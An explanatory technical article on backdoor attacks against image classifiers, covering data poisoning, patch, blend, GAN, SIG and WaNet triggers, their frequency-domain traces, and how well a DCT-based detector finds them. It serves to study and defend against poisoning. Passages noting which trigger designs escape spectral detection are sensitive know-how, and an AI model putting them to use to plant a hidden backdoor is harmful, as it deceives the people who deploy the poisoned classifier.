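# Frequency-domain triggers and spectral detection in image backdoors

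## Images as sums of waves, and how a backdoor is planted

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, lorry or stop sign. Its makers train it by running thousands of labelled images through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. A backdoor attack exploits this dependence on examples to teach the network one extra rule, which is to output a label of the attacker's choosing whenever an image contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The network works as its owner expects on all other images, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor.

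The first triggers were patterns drawn in pixels, such as a small square in a corner, a pair of glasses, or a faint overlay of another picture. Since 2021, some research has worked instead with the image's spectrum, which describes the same image by how much of it varies slowly from one side to the other and how much varies rapidly. Defenders search the spectrum for traces of triggers, and attackers write triggers directly into it.

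### Data poisoning

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the training images. The attacker picks a target label $t$ and a trigger, applies the trigger to a small number of images, changes their labels to $t$ and mixes them into the training set. Training then runs as normal. If $T(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger applied, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer), training looks for

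$$\theta_p=\arg\min_\theta\Big[\sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\sum_j L(f_\theta(T(x_j)),t)\Big].$$

The first sum runs over the clean images and the second over the poisoned ones. The poisoned images may have nothing in common except the trigger, which always comes with the label $t$, so the easiest way to shrink the second sum is to learn to recognise the trigger. Clean images do not contain the trigger, so learning this hardly increases the first sum.

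Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that a network can learn the two rules with little interference between them. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they put a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images, and relabelled each marked digit as the next one up. A network without the backdoor misclassified 0.50% of clean digits, and the backdoored network misclassified 0.48%. The backdoored network also gave the attacker's label on more than 99% of marked digits, and some of the filters in its first layer responded only to the mark. They also trained a traffic-sign detector to classify a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign, which worked on 90.3% of stop signs. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it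 as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the whole training run. The victim sends a network design and a data set to an outside company, the attacker, which returns trained weights. The attacker can poison any number of images, alter the training settings, or set weights by hand. Gu and colleagues needed some of this control in practice, because training in some of their MNIST attacks converged only after they changed the step size and batch size.

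A poison-only attacker can add images to the training set but does not train the network or know its design. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied this case on face recognition in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, and assumed that the attacker had not seen the rest of the training data either. About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, studied an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows the network design and the training algorithm but does not run the training. With 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs in ten classes), their networks kept a normal 92–93% accuracy on clean images and gave the attacker's chosen label to close to 90% of images carrying the trigger.

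Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) point out in *Fine-Pruning* that an attack is more alarming if a weak attacker can carry it out, while a defence is more convincing if it holds against a strong one. The type of attacker also determines which images the victim can inspect. A poison-only attacker's training images have to get past anyone who inspects the data set. An attacker who does the training himself never has to show the victim those images, so the victim can inspect only the triggered images the attacker submits later.

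### How researchers score attacks and defences

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that carries the trigger. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on test images without the trigger, and an attacker wants it to match that of a network trained on clean data. Average clean accuracy can hide a larger drop in one class. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the sticker, average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

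Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the target label. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a recent survey (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), defines it over the whole test distribution. Taken literally, that definition gives a network without a backdoor a rate of about 10% on a balanced ten-class test, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. Many experimenters leave those images out, so small differences between papers are not very informative.

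For defences that flag individual images, the detection rate is the share of poisoned images flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images flagged. Judging a detector requires both rates, since flagging every image gives a perfect detection rate.

The last measure concerns how much the trigger alters the picture. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, compares the original and the altered image pixel by pixel. With brightness levels from 0 to 255 and MSE for the mean squared difference,

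$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}\ \text{decibels}.$$

A higher PSNR means less change. At 30 decibels the typical (root-mean-square) difference is about 8 levels per pixel, and at 40 it is about 2.5. PSNR is only a rough guide to what people notice. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (Hammoud and Ghanem, 2021) compares attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The BadNets patch scores 27.03 decibels, and Blend, which mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image, scores 19.18. The patch is plainly visible, but it scores higher because it changes few pixels and PSNR averages the change over the whole image.

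### The standard defences

Papers on new triggers usually test them against the same few defences, and all of these predate the interest in spectra.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) inspects a trained network. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch of pixels that pushes every image to that label. An unusually small patch for one label suggests a backdoor. The method measures how far the smallest patch lies from the median size, in units of the typical spread, and *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) gives the customary threshold as 2. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search sometimes gets stuck and misses even ordinary patch triggers. The method is still in use, and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) includes it among its tests.

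*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests incoming images one at a time by blending each with many other pictures and recording the network's predictions. The predictions vary for a clean image, but a trigger that survives the blending keeps producing the target label. STRIP therefore flags an image as poisoned when its predictions vary unusually little (low entropy).

Fine-pruning is meant to repair the network without finding the trigger. Liu and colleagues remove neurons that stay dormant on clean images, which they expect to contain the backdoor, and then retrain briefly on clean data. They added the retraining because an attacker who expects pruning can push the backdoor into the same neurons that handle clean images. In the best case, the combination reduced attack success to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4%.

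Grad-CAM is a general tool for explaining a network's decisions. It uses the gradients of a class's score to draw a heat map of the image regions that contributed most to that score. A person can then check whether the network labeled a picture of a dog based on the dog or on a bright spot in the corner.

Neural Cleanse and Grad-CAM inspection both work best when the trigger occupies a small area. Attackers became interested in frequencies largely because a change to one frequency alters every pixel slightly.

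Despite its name, the "spectral signatures" defence of Tran and colleagues analyses a network's internal features rather than image frequencies. It trains a network on the suspect data, takes the features for all images of one class, subtracts their average, and finds the direction in which they vary most (the top singular vector of the resulting matrix). Poisoned images tend to lie far out along this direction, so the method deletes the images that lie farthest out and retrains the network. "Spectral" here refers to the singular values or eigenvalues of a matrix. Tran and colleagues also tried the calculation on raw pixels, but the signal was too weak to detect. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses "spectral signature" in this sense. From here on, "spectrum" always means the set of frequency components of an image.

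### An image as a sum of cosines

The discrete cosine transform, DCT, rewrites a grid of pixel values as a weighted sum of cosine patterns. For an image with $N_1\times N_2$ pixels $g_{x,y}$, the weight of each pattern, its coefficient, is

$$D_{k_x,k_y}=\sum_{x,\,y}g_{x,y}\,c_{k_x}(x)\,c_{k_y}(y),\qquad c_k(n)=w(k)\cos\frac{(2n+1)\,k\,\pi}{2N}.$$

The sum runs over all pixels, numbered from 0 along each axis, and $k_x$ and $k_y$ count how fast the pattern oscillates across and down the image. The factors $w(0)=\sqrt{1/N}$ and $w(k)=\sqrt{2/N}$ for $k>0$, with $N$ the length of the axis in question, make the transform orthonormal, a property whose use will appear shortly. (The version printed by Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, has factors half this size. That divides every coefficient by four and leaves the shape of the spectrum alone.)

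A single row of eight pixels is enough to see it work. Let the row brighten steadily: 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80. The coefficient for $k=0$ is the sum, 360, times $\sqrt{1/8}$, which gives 127.28. It records the average brightness and nothing else. For $k=1$ the cosine takes the values 0.981, 0.831, 0.556 and 0.195 and then the same four in reverse order with a minus sign. Multiplying by the pixels and adding gives −128.85, and the factor $\sqrt{2/8}=0.5$ brings this to −64.42. The sign is negative because the cosine falls from left to right while the row rises. The rest follow in the same way:

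| $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 127.28 | −64.42 | 0 | −6.73 | 0 | −2.01 | 0 | −0.51 |

The zeros are exact because patterns with even $k$ are symmetric about the middle of the row, while a steady rise is antisymmetric once its average is subtracted, so the products cancel when summed. The coefficient for $k=1$ accounts for 98.8% of the row's squared deviation from its average. Rebuilding the row from only the first two coefficients gives 13.4, 18.2, 27.1, 38.7, 51.3, 62.9, 71.8, 76.6, which is never more than 3.5 levels off. JPEG compression relies on this by storing the few large coefficients precisely and the small ones coarsely or not at all.

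Three properties of the transform recur in almost every attack and defence that uses it.

The transform turns eight pixels into eight coefficients, and the inverse transform returns the same eight pixels exactly. An attacker can therefore transform an image, edit its spectrum and transform it back. The only loss comes at the end, when the edited values must be converted back to whole numbers between 0 and 255.

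The transform from pixels to frequencies is linear, so adding a trigger to an image adds the trigger's coefficients to the image's coefficients, whatever the image shows.

The orthonormal form of the transform also preserves the sum of squares. The squares of the eight pixels add up to 20,400, and so do the squares of the eight coefficients. Because the transform is linear, the same holds for changes. Adding 20 to the coefficient for $k=4$ moves every pixel in the row up or down by 7.07, for a total squared change of 8 × 50 = 400. Adding 20 to a single pixel also gives 400. Both edits therefore have a PSNR of 31.1 decibels, though the first spreads a faint ripple over the whole row and the second changes only one pixel. An attacker who works in the spectrum can thus set a trigger's PSNR before computing the pixel values.

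### Amplitude and phase

The discrete Fourier transform, DFT, does a similar job with waves that can start anywhere in their cycle:

$$F_{u,v}=\sum_{x=0}^{N_1-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N_2-1}g_{x,y}\,e^{-2\pi i\left(ux/N_1+vy/N_2\right)}.$$

Each coefficient is a complex number $a+ib$ that describes one wave. The amplitude $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ measures the wave's strength, and the phase, the angle of the complex number, determines where its peaks fall. Shifting a pattern sideways, with wraparound at the edge, changes the phases but not the amplitudes. Some attacks alter only the amplitudes, which tends to keep the outlines of objects in place.

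The DFT is also linear and invertible, and with a factor of $1/\sqrt{N_1N_2}$ in front it too preserves total squared size. When two images are added, their complex coefficients add, but their amplitudes generally do not, because two waves of the same frequency can cancel.

The DFT and DCT can give different amounts of high frequency for the same picture. The DFT treats the row as if it repeated end to end, so in the example a pixel of 80 sits next to a pixel of 10, and the transform needs high-frequency waves to represent the jump. With the size-preserving factor, the amplitude at the highest frequency is 14.1. The DCT treats the row as if it were mirrored at each end, which creates no such jump, and its last coefficient is only 0.51. A detector trained on DCT spectra will therefore need changes to work on DFT spectra.

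### Brightness and colour

A colour image is three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and researchers transform each grid separately. Many first convert the image to one brightness channel, $Y=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B$, and two colour channels, $U=0.492(B-Y)$ and $V=0.877(R-Y)$.

People notice changes in $U$ and $V$ much less than changes in $Y$, especially in fine detail. The eye gets its brightness signal by adding the outputs of the two most common kinds of cone cell, which sit close enough together to resolve small features. Colour signals come from differences between kinds of cone, and the cones that respond to blue light are sparse, so fine colour detail blurs away. JPEG encoders commonly store the colour channels at reduced resolution for this reason, and few viewers notice. Attackers can also exploit this lower sensitivity to colour. Adding 10 levels to blue throughout an image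 raises $Y$ by only 1.1, but a classifier receives the blue channel in the same form as red and green, so its input changes by the full 10 levels.

### The spectrum of an ordinary photograph

Researchers usually display a DCT spectrum as a heatmap, where each cell is one coefficient and its colour shows the coefficient's size. The top left cell is the average brightness. Cells further right represent patterns that vary faster from side to side, and cells further down represent patterns that vary faster from top to bottom, so the bottom right corner holds the finest checkerboard-like detail. DFT heatmaps often look different because many authors, including Hammoud and Ghanem, shift the low frequencies to the centre.

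Zeng and colleagues averaged the spectra of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and, separately, of 1,000 larger photographs from PubFig, a collection of faces of public figures. Heatmaps of both averages are brightest at the top left and fade towards the bottom right. Studies of natural scenes had found this pattern long before, and Zeng and colleagues quote the usual rule that the spectrum along a given axis falls off roughly as $1/f^\alpha$, where $f$ is the frequency and $\alpha$ is about 2. That exponent applies to power, which is squared amplitude, while amplitude falls roughly as $1/f$. Power therefore drops to about a quarter when the frequency doubles, and to about 1/256 at sixteen times the lowest frequency.

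Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies because sky, skin, walls and road surfaces change gradually. A pixel is usually close in value to its neighbours, like the pixels in the brightening row above. Sharp jumps occur at edges, which cover a small part of most pictures. A single photograph of gravel or foliage can depart a good deal from this pattern, but averaged over thousands of images, the high-frequency corner of the heatmap is reliably almost empty. Zeng and colleagues found that pixel-made triggers leave excess energy in that corner, known as high-frequency artifacts.

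## Why patches, blends and generated triggers leave high-frequency traces

Zeng and colleagues applied eight published triggers to images from CIFAR-10 and PubFig and compared their average DCT spectra with those of the clean images. They applied the generated trigger only to PubFig, because CIFAR-10 images are too small for a generative network to edit usefully. They applied the two invisible perturbations only to CIFAR-10, following the original experiments, which used small images.

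| Trigger | What it does to the image | CIFAR-10 | PubFig |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets square | Replaces a small square with white | yes | yes |
| Trojan square | Replaces a square with a computed pattern | yes | yes |
| Natural-image patch | Pastes in a piece of another picture | yes | yes |
| Trojan watermark | Adds a mark on top of the image | yes | yes |
| Hello Kitty blend | Mixes a cartoon faintly into the whole image | yes | yes |
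| $L_2$ invisible | Changes many pixels, with a cap on the total squared change | yes | no |
| $L_0$ invisible | Changes only a few pixels | yes | no |
| GAN-made feature | Gives a face a generated trait, such as a smile | no | yes |

For every trigger, the average spectrum of the triggered images had strong high-frequency content that the clean average lacked. The same was true on two traffic-sign datasets, one German (10,000 images) and one Chinese (4,170). Because the triggers have little in common, Zeng and colleagues looked for the cause in each type separately. Their explanations are short and given mostly in words, and one of them needs correcting.

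### Patches

A small patch is confined in space, and any such pattern has to be spread out in frequency. For example, in the brightening row of eight pixels from the background section (10, 20, 30 and so on up to 80), raising the fourth pixel from 40 to 80 is the same as adding a row that is zero everywhere except for a 40 in fourth place. The transform is linear, so the new coefficients are the old ones plus those of the added row.

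| $k$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 127.28 | −64.42 | 0 | −6.73 | 0 | −2.01 | 0 | −0.51 |
| Change | 14.14 | 3.90 | −18.48 | −11.11 | 14.14 | 16.63 | −7.65 | −19.62 |
| New row | 141.42 | −60.52 | −18.48 | −17.85 | 14.14 | 14.62 | −7.65 | −20.12 |

All eight coefficients change. The largest change is at $k=7$, but that depends on which pixel is edited; averaged over all eight positions, the squared change is the same at every frequency. The change stands out at high frequencies because the original row has almost nothing there. The coefficients from $k=4$ upwards held 0.1% of the row's squared deviation from its average before the edit and 17% after it. The coefficient for $k=1$, which was already large, hardly changes. In a full image the same thing happens along both axes, so a small square also changes coefficients in the otherwise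 empty bottom right corner of the heatmap.

A large patch leaves a much weaker high-frequency trace than a small one for the same total squared change. Raising the last four pixels by 20 each gives the same total squared change, and hence the same PSNR, as raising one pixel by 40. But the four-pixel step puts only 4% of that change into the upper half of the frequencies, compared with 57% for the single pixel. The large patch still leaves some trace because sharp edges always add some high-frequency energy.

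Zeng and colleagues write that patching an image adds the trigger's spectrum to the image's own. That is exact for the Trojan watermark, which they describe as a plain sum. A square that replaces pixels works slightly differently, and Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, give a formula that covers both patches and blends:

$$x'=x+m\odot(t-x).$$

Here $t$ is the trigger picture, $m$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For a solid patch, $m$ is 1 inside the square and 0 outside, so stamping the patch adds the difference between the trigger and the pixels it covers. A white square adds a lot to a dark road but almost nothing to an overcast sky, so the trace varies from image to image even though the trigger stays the same.

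### Blends

If $m$ has the same small value $\alpha$ everywhere, the formula becomes a weighted average, $x'=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha t$. Averaging two ordinary photographs this way does not make neighbouring pixels differ more, although Zeng and colleagues suggest that mixing two unrelated images could, and attribute the blend's artifacts to this.

Take any one frequency above zero. Let $P_x$ be the average squared coefficient of the clean images there, and $P_t$ the squared coefficient of the trigger picture. The coefficients of unrelated images agree in sign about as often as they disagree, so the cross term averages out and the blended images have

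$$P'=(1-\alpha)^2P_x+\alpha^2P_t.$$

If the trigger picture is a typical photograph, $P_t$ is about equal to $P_x$. With $\alpha=0.2$, the blend then has 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 of the original power at every frequency, including the highest. The differences between neighbouring pixels follow the same formula, so they also shrink. Blending two photographs therefore gives a picture with slightly less contrast and a spectrum of the usual shape.

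An excess appears only if $P'$ is greater than $P_x$, which requires

$$\frac{P_t}{P_x}>\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha=0.2$, the trigger picture needs more than 9 times the power of the clean images at that frequency, or 3 times the amplitude. For $\alpha=0.1$, it needs more than 19 times the power. A cartoon such as Hello Kitty could plausibly have this much power at high frequencies because it consists of dark outlines on flat colour, but a snapshot of a beach could not, because photographs are softer.

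Other details of the blending can also produce an excess. If the attacker adds $\alpha t$ without dimming the original, power rises at every frequency, but only by 4% for a typical photograph at $\alpha=0.2$. Clipping values above 255 creates flat areas with abrupt borders. Zeng and colleagues describe their blend only as patching in another image with a small weight, so it is hard to know which of these effects produced the excess in their heatmaps.

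Blended triggers leave traces that a detector can find in practice. Later papers tested the detector of Zeng and colleagues and reported its AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one (0.5 is guessing). *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) reports at least 0.96 for blended triggers on all five data sets. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, blended Hello Kitty into CIFAR-10 images and got about 0.8. The two groups may also have trained the detector differently, so the blending recipe alone may not explain the gap.

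### Perturbations that are themselves high-frequency

Zeng and colleagues call the $L_2$ trigger a high-frequency perturbation in its own right. Its high frequencies come from the way the attacker searches for the pattern, not from the cap on its size, because an attacker can distribute a fixed total of squared change over any frequencies. Zeng and colleagues noticed in their experiments that following a network's gradients tends to produce isolated spikes.

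Even a perturbation spread evenly across all frequencies would show up at the high end. Random noise with a typical size of 5 levels adds about 25, on average, to every squared coefficient. In the brightening row, the squared coefficients for $k=1$, 3, 5 and 7 are 4,150, 45, 4 and 0.3, so the noise is negligible compared with the first but much larger than the last two.

*Checkerboard* (2026) uses an extreme trigger whose default version alternates from one pixel to the next. In a row of eight pixels, a pattern alternating between +10 and −10 has 82% of its energy in the coefficient $k=7$. A defender can therefore remove much of the trigger's effect by setting a square block of coefficients in the bottom right corner to zero and transforming back. A coarser checkerboard has its energy at lower frequencies and survives this treatment much better. The high frequency of this sort of trigger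 is therefore partly a design choice, and an attacker who expects spectral defences can choose a lower one.

### Generated triggers

A GAN-made trigger gets its high-frequency trace from the way the generator enlarges images. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is an image generator trained against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. The generator starts from a short list of numbers and enlarges it into a full image in steps, usually doubling the width and height each time. Each doubling leaves gaps between the known pixels that the generator has to fill. If it copies the nearest pixel, 10, 30 becomes 10, 10, 30, 30, which has the abrupt steps of a much coarser picture.

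Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, tested whether this filling-in causes the traces. They had already averaged 10,000 images from each of four GANs trained on dog photographs and found that the spectra often contained a grid-like pattern absent from the real photographs. They then trained three versions of one generator, StyleGAN, on bedroom pictures. The first copied the nearest pixel, the second smoothed the copies with a short filter (weights 1, 2, 1), and the third used a longer filter (1, 4, 6, 4, 1). The artifacts weakened as the filter got longer. Giudice, Guarnera and Battiato (2021), in *Fighting Deepfakes by Detecting GAN DCT Anomalies*, also found traces in DCT coefficients, which differed between GAN designs.

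Zeng and colleagues, relying on Frank and colleagues, call the artifacts inevitable. The bedroom experiment supports a weaker claim, since a better filter reduced the artifacts. The trace also has little to do with the backdoor. A harmless portrait retouched with the same GAN would carry it, and a photograph of someone actually smiling would not, even if the network had learned to treat a smile as the trigger.

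### Stripes and warps

The survey left out two well-known triggers, and the reasoning so far predicts different results for them.

SIG adds faint sinusoidal stripes, which *TCAP* (2026) describes as a change of pixel values by a sine function with a set amplitude and frequency. Unlike a patch, a sine wave is spread over the whole image and concentrated in frequency. Six stripes across an image 32 pixels wide would appear near $k=12$ on a scale from 0 to 31, in the middle of the top row of the heatmap, and leave the high-frequency corner empty. Huang and colleagues found the detector weak against SIG on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.63 on training images and 0.56 on test images. The stripes leave quite a sharp mark in the spectrum, but at a frequency where a detector trained on high-frequency artifacts is unlikely to pick it up.

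WaNet warps the image slightly without pasting anything in. Each new pixel takes its value from a nearby point in the original, usually one between pixels, so the program has to interpolate, which blurs the image. At a point halfway between two neighbours, interpolation returns their average. This removes a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel and leaves 71% of the amplitude of one that repeats every four pixels. A smooth warp should therefore remove high-frequency content.

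The detector's results fit this. Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.461 for WaNet on CIFAR-10 and 0.428 on Tiny ImageNet, against 0.891 and 0.864 for BadNets. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage* reports AUROCs for WaNet between 0.43 and 0.66 over five data sets and several networks. Scores under 0.5 mean that the detector rated warped images slightly less suspicious than clean ones, as expected if warping had removed fine detail. The scores don't prove that this is the reason, and Guo and colleagues also included noisy copies of both clean and poisoned images in their test, which makes high frequencies harder to compare.

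Huang and colleagues got 0.96 and 0.97 for WaNet with the same kind of detector, and their appendix contains a likely explanation. In *WaNet* (2021), Nguyen and Tran controlled the training of eight backdoored networks, using eight random warps, and triggered CIFAR-10 images produced the attacker's label 99.40% of the time on average. Huang and colleagues let their attacker only poison data and found the original settings too weak, so they enlarged the grid that controls the warp to 32×32, one control point for every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. Neighbouring pixels can then shift in unrelated directions, which is something like scrambling and creates high frequencies. If that is right, the smooth warp escaped the detector but required control over training, while the version that worked with poisoning alone was rough enough to detect.

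### What an averaged heatmap hides

The survey's evidence consists of averages over thousands of images, which can reveal differences far too small to see in a single image. Suppose a trigger raises the size of a coefficient by a fifth of its standard deviation across images. The averages for 10,000 clean and 10,000 poisoned images would differ by about 14 standard errors, far more than chance would explain. But if the values follow a bell curve, guessing that the image with the larger coefficient is the poisoned one would be right only about 56% of the time for a pair of one clean and one poisoned image.

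The BadNets square on CIFAR-10 has a plainly abnormal average spectrum, but when Zeng and colleagues trained a simple detector that takes a weighted sum of the frequency coefficients, it flagged only 28% of the images with the square. Its overall accuracy implies that it also flagged about 21% of clean images, so it did barely better than chance. The same detector caught nearly all the images with a Trojan watermark, and larger networks did much better on BadNets by combining the coefficients in more complicated ways.

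Zeng and colleagues also averaged only images they knew to be poisoned. A defender with a suspect data set does not know which images are poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an average over the whole set contains a hundredth of the excess.

The method of averaging can also exaggerate the trace. Zeng and colleagues modelled their heatmaps on those of Frank and colleagues, who write the plotted quantity as the expected value of the transform itself. Taken literally, that is an average of signed numbers. Coefficients from different photographs have different signs and mostly cancel, so averaging 10,000 images shrinks them to about a hundredth of their usual size. A trigger that adds the same pattern to every image does not cancel, so it would look far stronger in the heatmap than in any single image. Taking absolute values first avoids this problem, but Zeng and colleagues describe their maps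 only as mean values. They also clipped the PubFig maps to a fixed range to make them easier to read, so the colours there are a poor guide to the size of the excess.

An image's spectrum does not show which part of the trigger the network has learned. Huang and colleagues took eight triggers that cover the whole image and, in the training images, kept each on only about 40% of the image's area, restoring the original pixels elsewhere. At test time, the full triggers still worked almost as well as before, and the SIG and WaNet triggers worked slightly better.

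## A detector trained on image spectra, and how often it errs

Zeng and colleagues used the high-frequency excess to build a small classifier that labels an image clean or poisoned from its DCT spectrum. This detector doesn't require access to the suspect network or knowledge of the attacker's trigger. A defender can run it on a training set before training starts, or on the images that users submit to a trained network.

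Training the detector requires both clean and poisoned images, but the defender has no poisoned ones, so Zeng and colleagues made substitutes. They altered copies of clean images in one of five ways: pasting in a white rectangle of random size and position, pasting in a rectangle of random colour, adding random noise, drawing a shadow of random shape, or blending in another image from the same set with a small weight. They then transformed the clean and altered images with the DCT and trained the detector to tell them apart. None of the triggers in their tests appeared in the training data.

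At least one later paper misdescribes this step. *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) says that the defender "collects a diverse set of known trigger patterns" and trains on images that carry them. The difference matters because a detector that needed real triggers would be of little use against a new attack. The five alterations still build in some assumptions. Zeng and colleagues chose them because they follow the same general methods as published attacks, and the random white rectangle closely resembles the BadNets square. None of the five resembles a smooth warp, the sort of trigger the detector missed in later tests. Zeng and colleagues did train on triggered images in one later experiment, to catch the smooth triggers they had designed themselves.

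For images 32 pixels wide, Zeng and colleagues used a detector with six convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the spectrum, and about 292,000 weights. For face photographs 224 pixels wide, they used a linear model, which only computes weighted sums of the 150,528 coefficients. They resized the faces to ten widths between 32 and 224 pixels and found that linear models worked well only above about 160 pixels. They suggest this is because a larger image has more high-frequency coefficients in which a trigger can show up.

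### Detection rates

Zeng and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and PubFig. For comparison, they also trained a detector on the pixels of the same images. The table shows their results averaged over the triggers, along with the false-positive rates derived later in this section.

| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | PubFig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images flagged, DCT | 98.0% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
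| Clean images flagged, DCT | 2.3% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Poisoned images flagged, pixels | 26.3% | 36.4% | 79.1% |
| Clean images flagged, pixels | 1.9% | 6–20% | 67% |

The 98.5% detection rate that Zeng and colleagues report is the mean over all 20 combinations of trigger and data set. The BadNets square was the hardest trigger to detect on all three sets, with rates of 90.5%, 92.6% and 96.9%. Most of the other rates were above 99%.

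These figures probably overstate the detector's performance a little. Zeng and colleagues did not train on the triggers, but they tried eight designs on CIFAR-10 and kept the one that detected every tested trigger well. A defender facing an unknown trigger could not have made that choice, because training accuracy is a poor guide to how well a design detects triggers. A three-layer network with up to 64 filters per layer reached 97.2% training accuracy and flagged 15% of the images with the $L_0$ invisible trigger. Doubling the filters raised training accuracy to 98.4% and detection to 98%. Adding two more layers raised training accuracy to 98.6% but lowered detection to 83%.

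### Why a transform that adds no information helps

The DCT is reversible, so the spectrum contains the same information as the pixels. Each DCT coefficient is a weighted sum of pixels, so any linear model on the coefficients can be rewritten as a linear model on the pixels. A linear pixel detector as good as the DCT one on PubFig therefore exists, but training did not find it, assuming the pixel comparison used the same linear model.

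The row of eight pixels from the background section, 10 to 80 in steps of 10, shows why high-frequency content is hard to find from pixels. The row's coefficient at the highest frequency, $k=7$, is −0.51. A detector that works on spectra gets this number as an input and needs only one weight to use it. A detector that works on pixels has to compute it with the weights 0.098, −0.278, 0.416, −0.490, 0.490, −0.416, 0.278 and −0.098. The individual products are as large as 25 and nearly cancel, so a 10% error in the fifth weight changes the sum by 2.5, about five times the size of the coefficient.

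Training has to reach this delicate balance in small steps, and the result depends on the training method. Under plain gradient descent, a linear model trained on pixels and one trained on an orthonormal spectrum stay equivalent at every step if they start out equivalent, so the DCT would give no advantage. Zeng and colleagues used Adam, which gives each weight its own step size and takes relatively larger steps where the gradients have been small. In a spectrum, each weight belongs to one frequency, so the weights on faint high frequencies can grow as fast as the rest. In pixels, every weight mixes all the frequencies, so Adam cannot speed up only the faint ones. This is the most likely explanation for the linear model, but Zeng and colleagues did not test it, and the scaling of the inputs may also have contributed.

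The transform also helps the convolutional network by making position correspond to frequency. A small filter sliding over pixels responds to the edge of a pasted square much as it responds to the edge of a roof. In a spectrum, the bottom right corner is nearly empty for most photographs, so the network only has to detect unusually large values there, whatever the picture shows. The pixel detector on CIFAR-10 flagged 1.4% of the images with a BadNets square and 1.9% of the clean ones, so it was no use for finding the square. It probably learned what the five alterations look like rather than the trace they share with real triggers.

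### False positives

Zeng and colleagues report accuracy and detection rate but not the false-positive rate, which follows from the other two. Half of each test set is clean, so accuracy $A$ is the average of the detection rate $D$ and the share of clean images that pass, $1-F$:

$$A=\frac{D+(1-F)}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad F=1+D-2A.$$

For BadNets on CIFAR-10, $D$ is 0.9050 and $A$ is 0.9410, so $F=0.023$. The other six triggers give the same $F$ to within 0.0002, as expected, because the clean half of the test does not depend on the trigger. On GTSRB, all seven triggers give $F=0.121$.

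A few of the published figures fail this check. The accuracy for GAN-made smiles on PubFig implies that the detector flagged 12% of clean faces, while the accuracies for the other five triggers imply 1.4%. The entry is identical to one in the GTSRB results, so it may be a copying error. The pixel detector's figures on GTSRB imply that it flagged 6% to 20% of clean images, depending on the trigger, so the table gives a range.

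A false-positive rate of 2.3% sounds low, but it applies to a much larger group of images than the detection rate does. If a share $p$ of the training set is poisoned, the share of flagged images that really are poisoned is

$$\frac{pD}{pD+(1-p)F}.$$

At a poisoning rate of 1%, CIFAR-10 has 500 poisoned and 49,500 clean training images. The detector flags 490 of the poisoned images and about 1,140 of the clean ones, so only 30% of the flagged images are poisoned.

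| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | PubFig |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69% | 30% | 79% |
| 1% | 30% | 8% | 42% |

This false-alarm rate is tolerable for a defender cleaning a training set, since throwing away 1,140 clean images out of 50,000 should reduce accuracy only slightly. False alarms are a bigger problem for a network in use, because each one means the system refuses a legitimate image. At a false-alarm rate of 12%, a traffic-sign reader would reject about one clean sign in eight.

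In a training set, missed images may matter more than false alarms. If an attacker poisons 5% of CIFAR-10 with the BadNets square, the detector misses 9.5% of the 2,500 poisoned images. About 240 then stay in the training set and make up 0.5% of it. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10 with BadNets and got a 100% attack success rate. Their patch may differ from the one Zeng and colleagues used, but a filter that removes nine in ten poisoned images can easily leave enough for a working backdoor.

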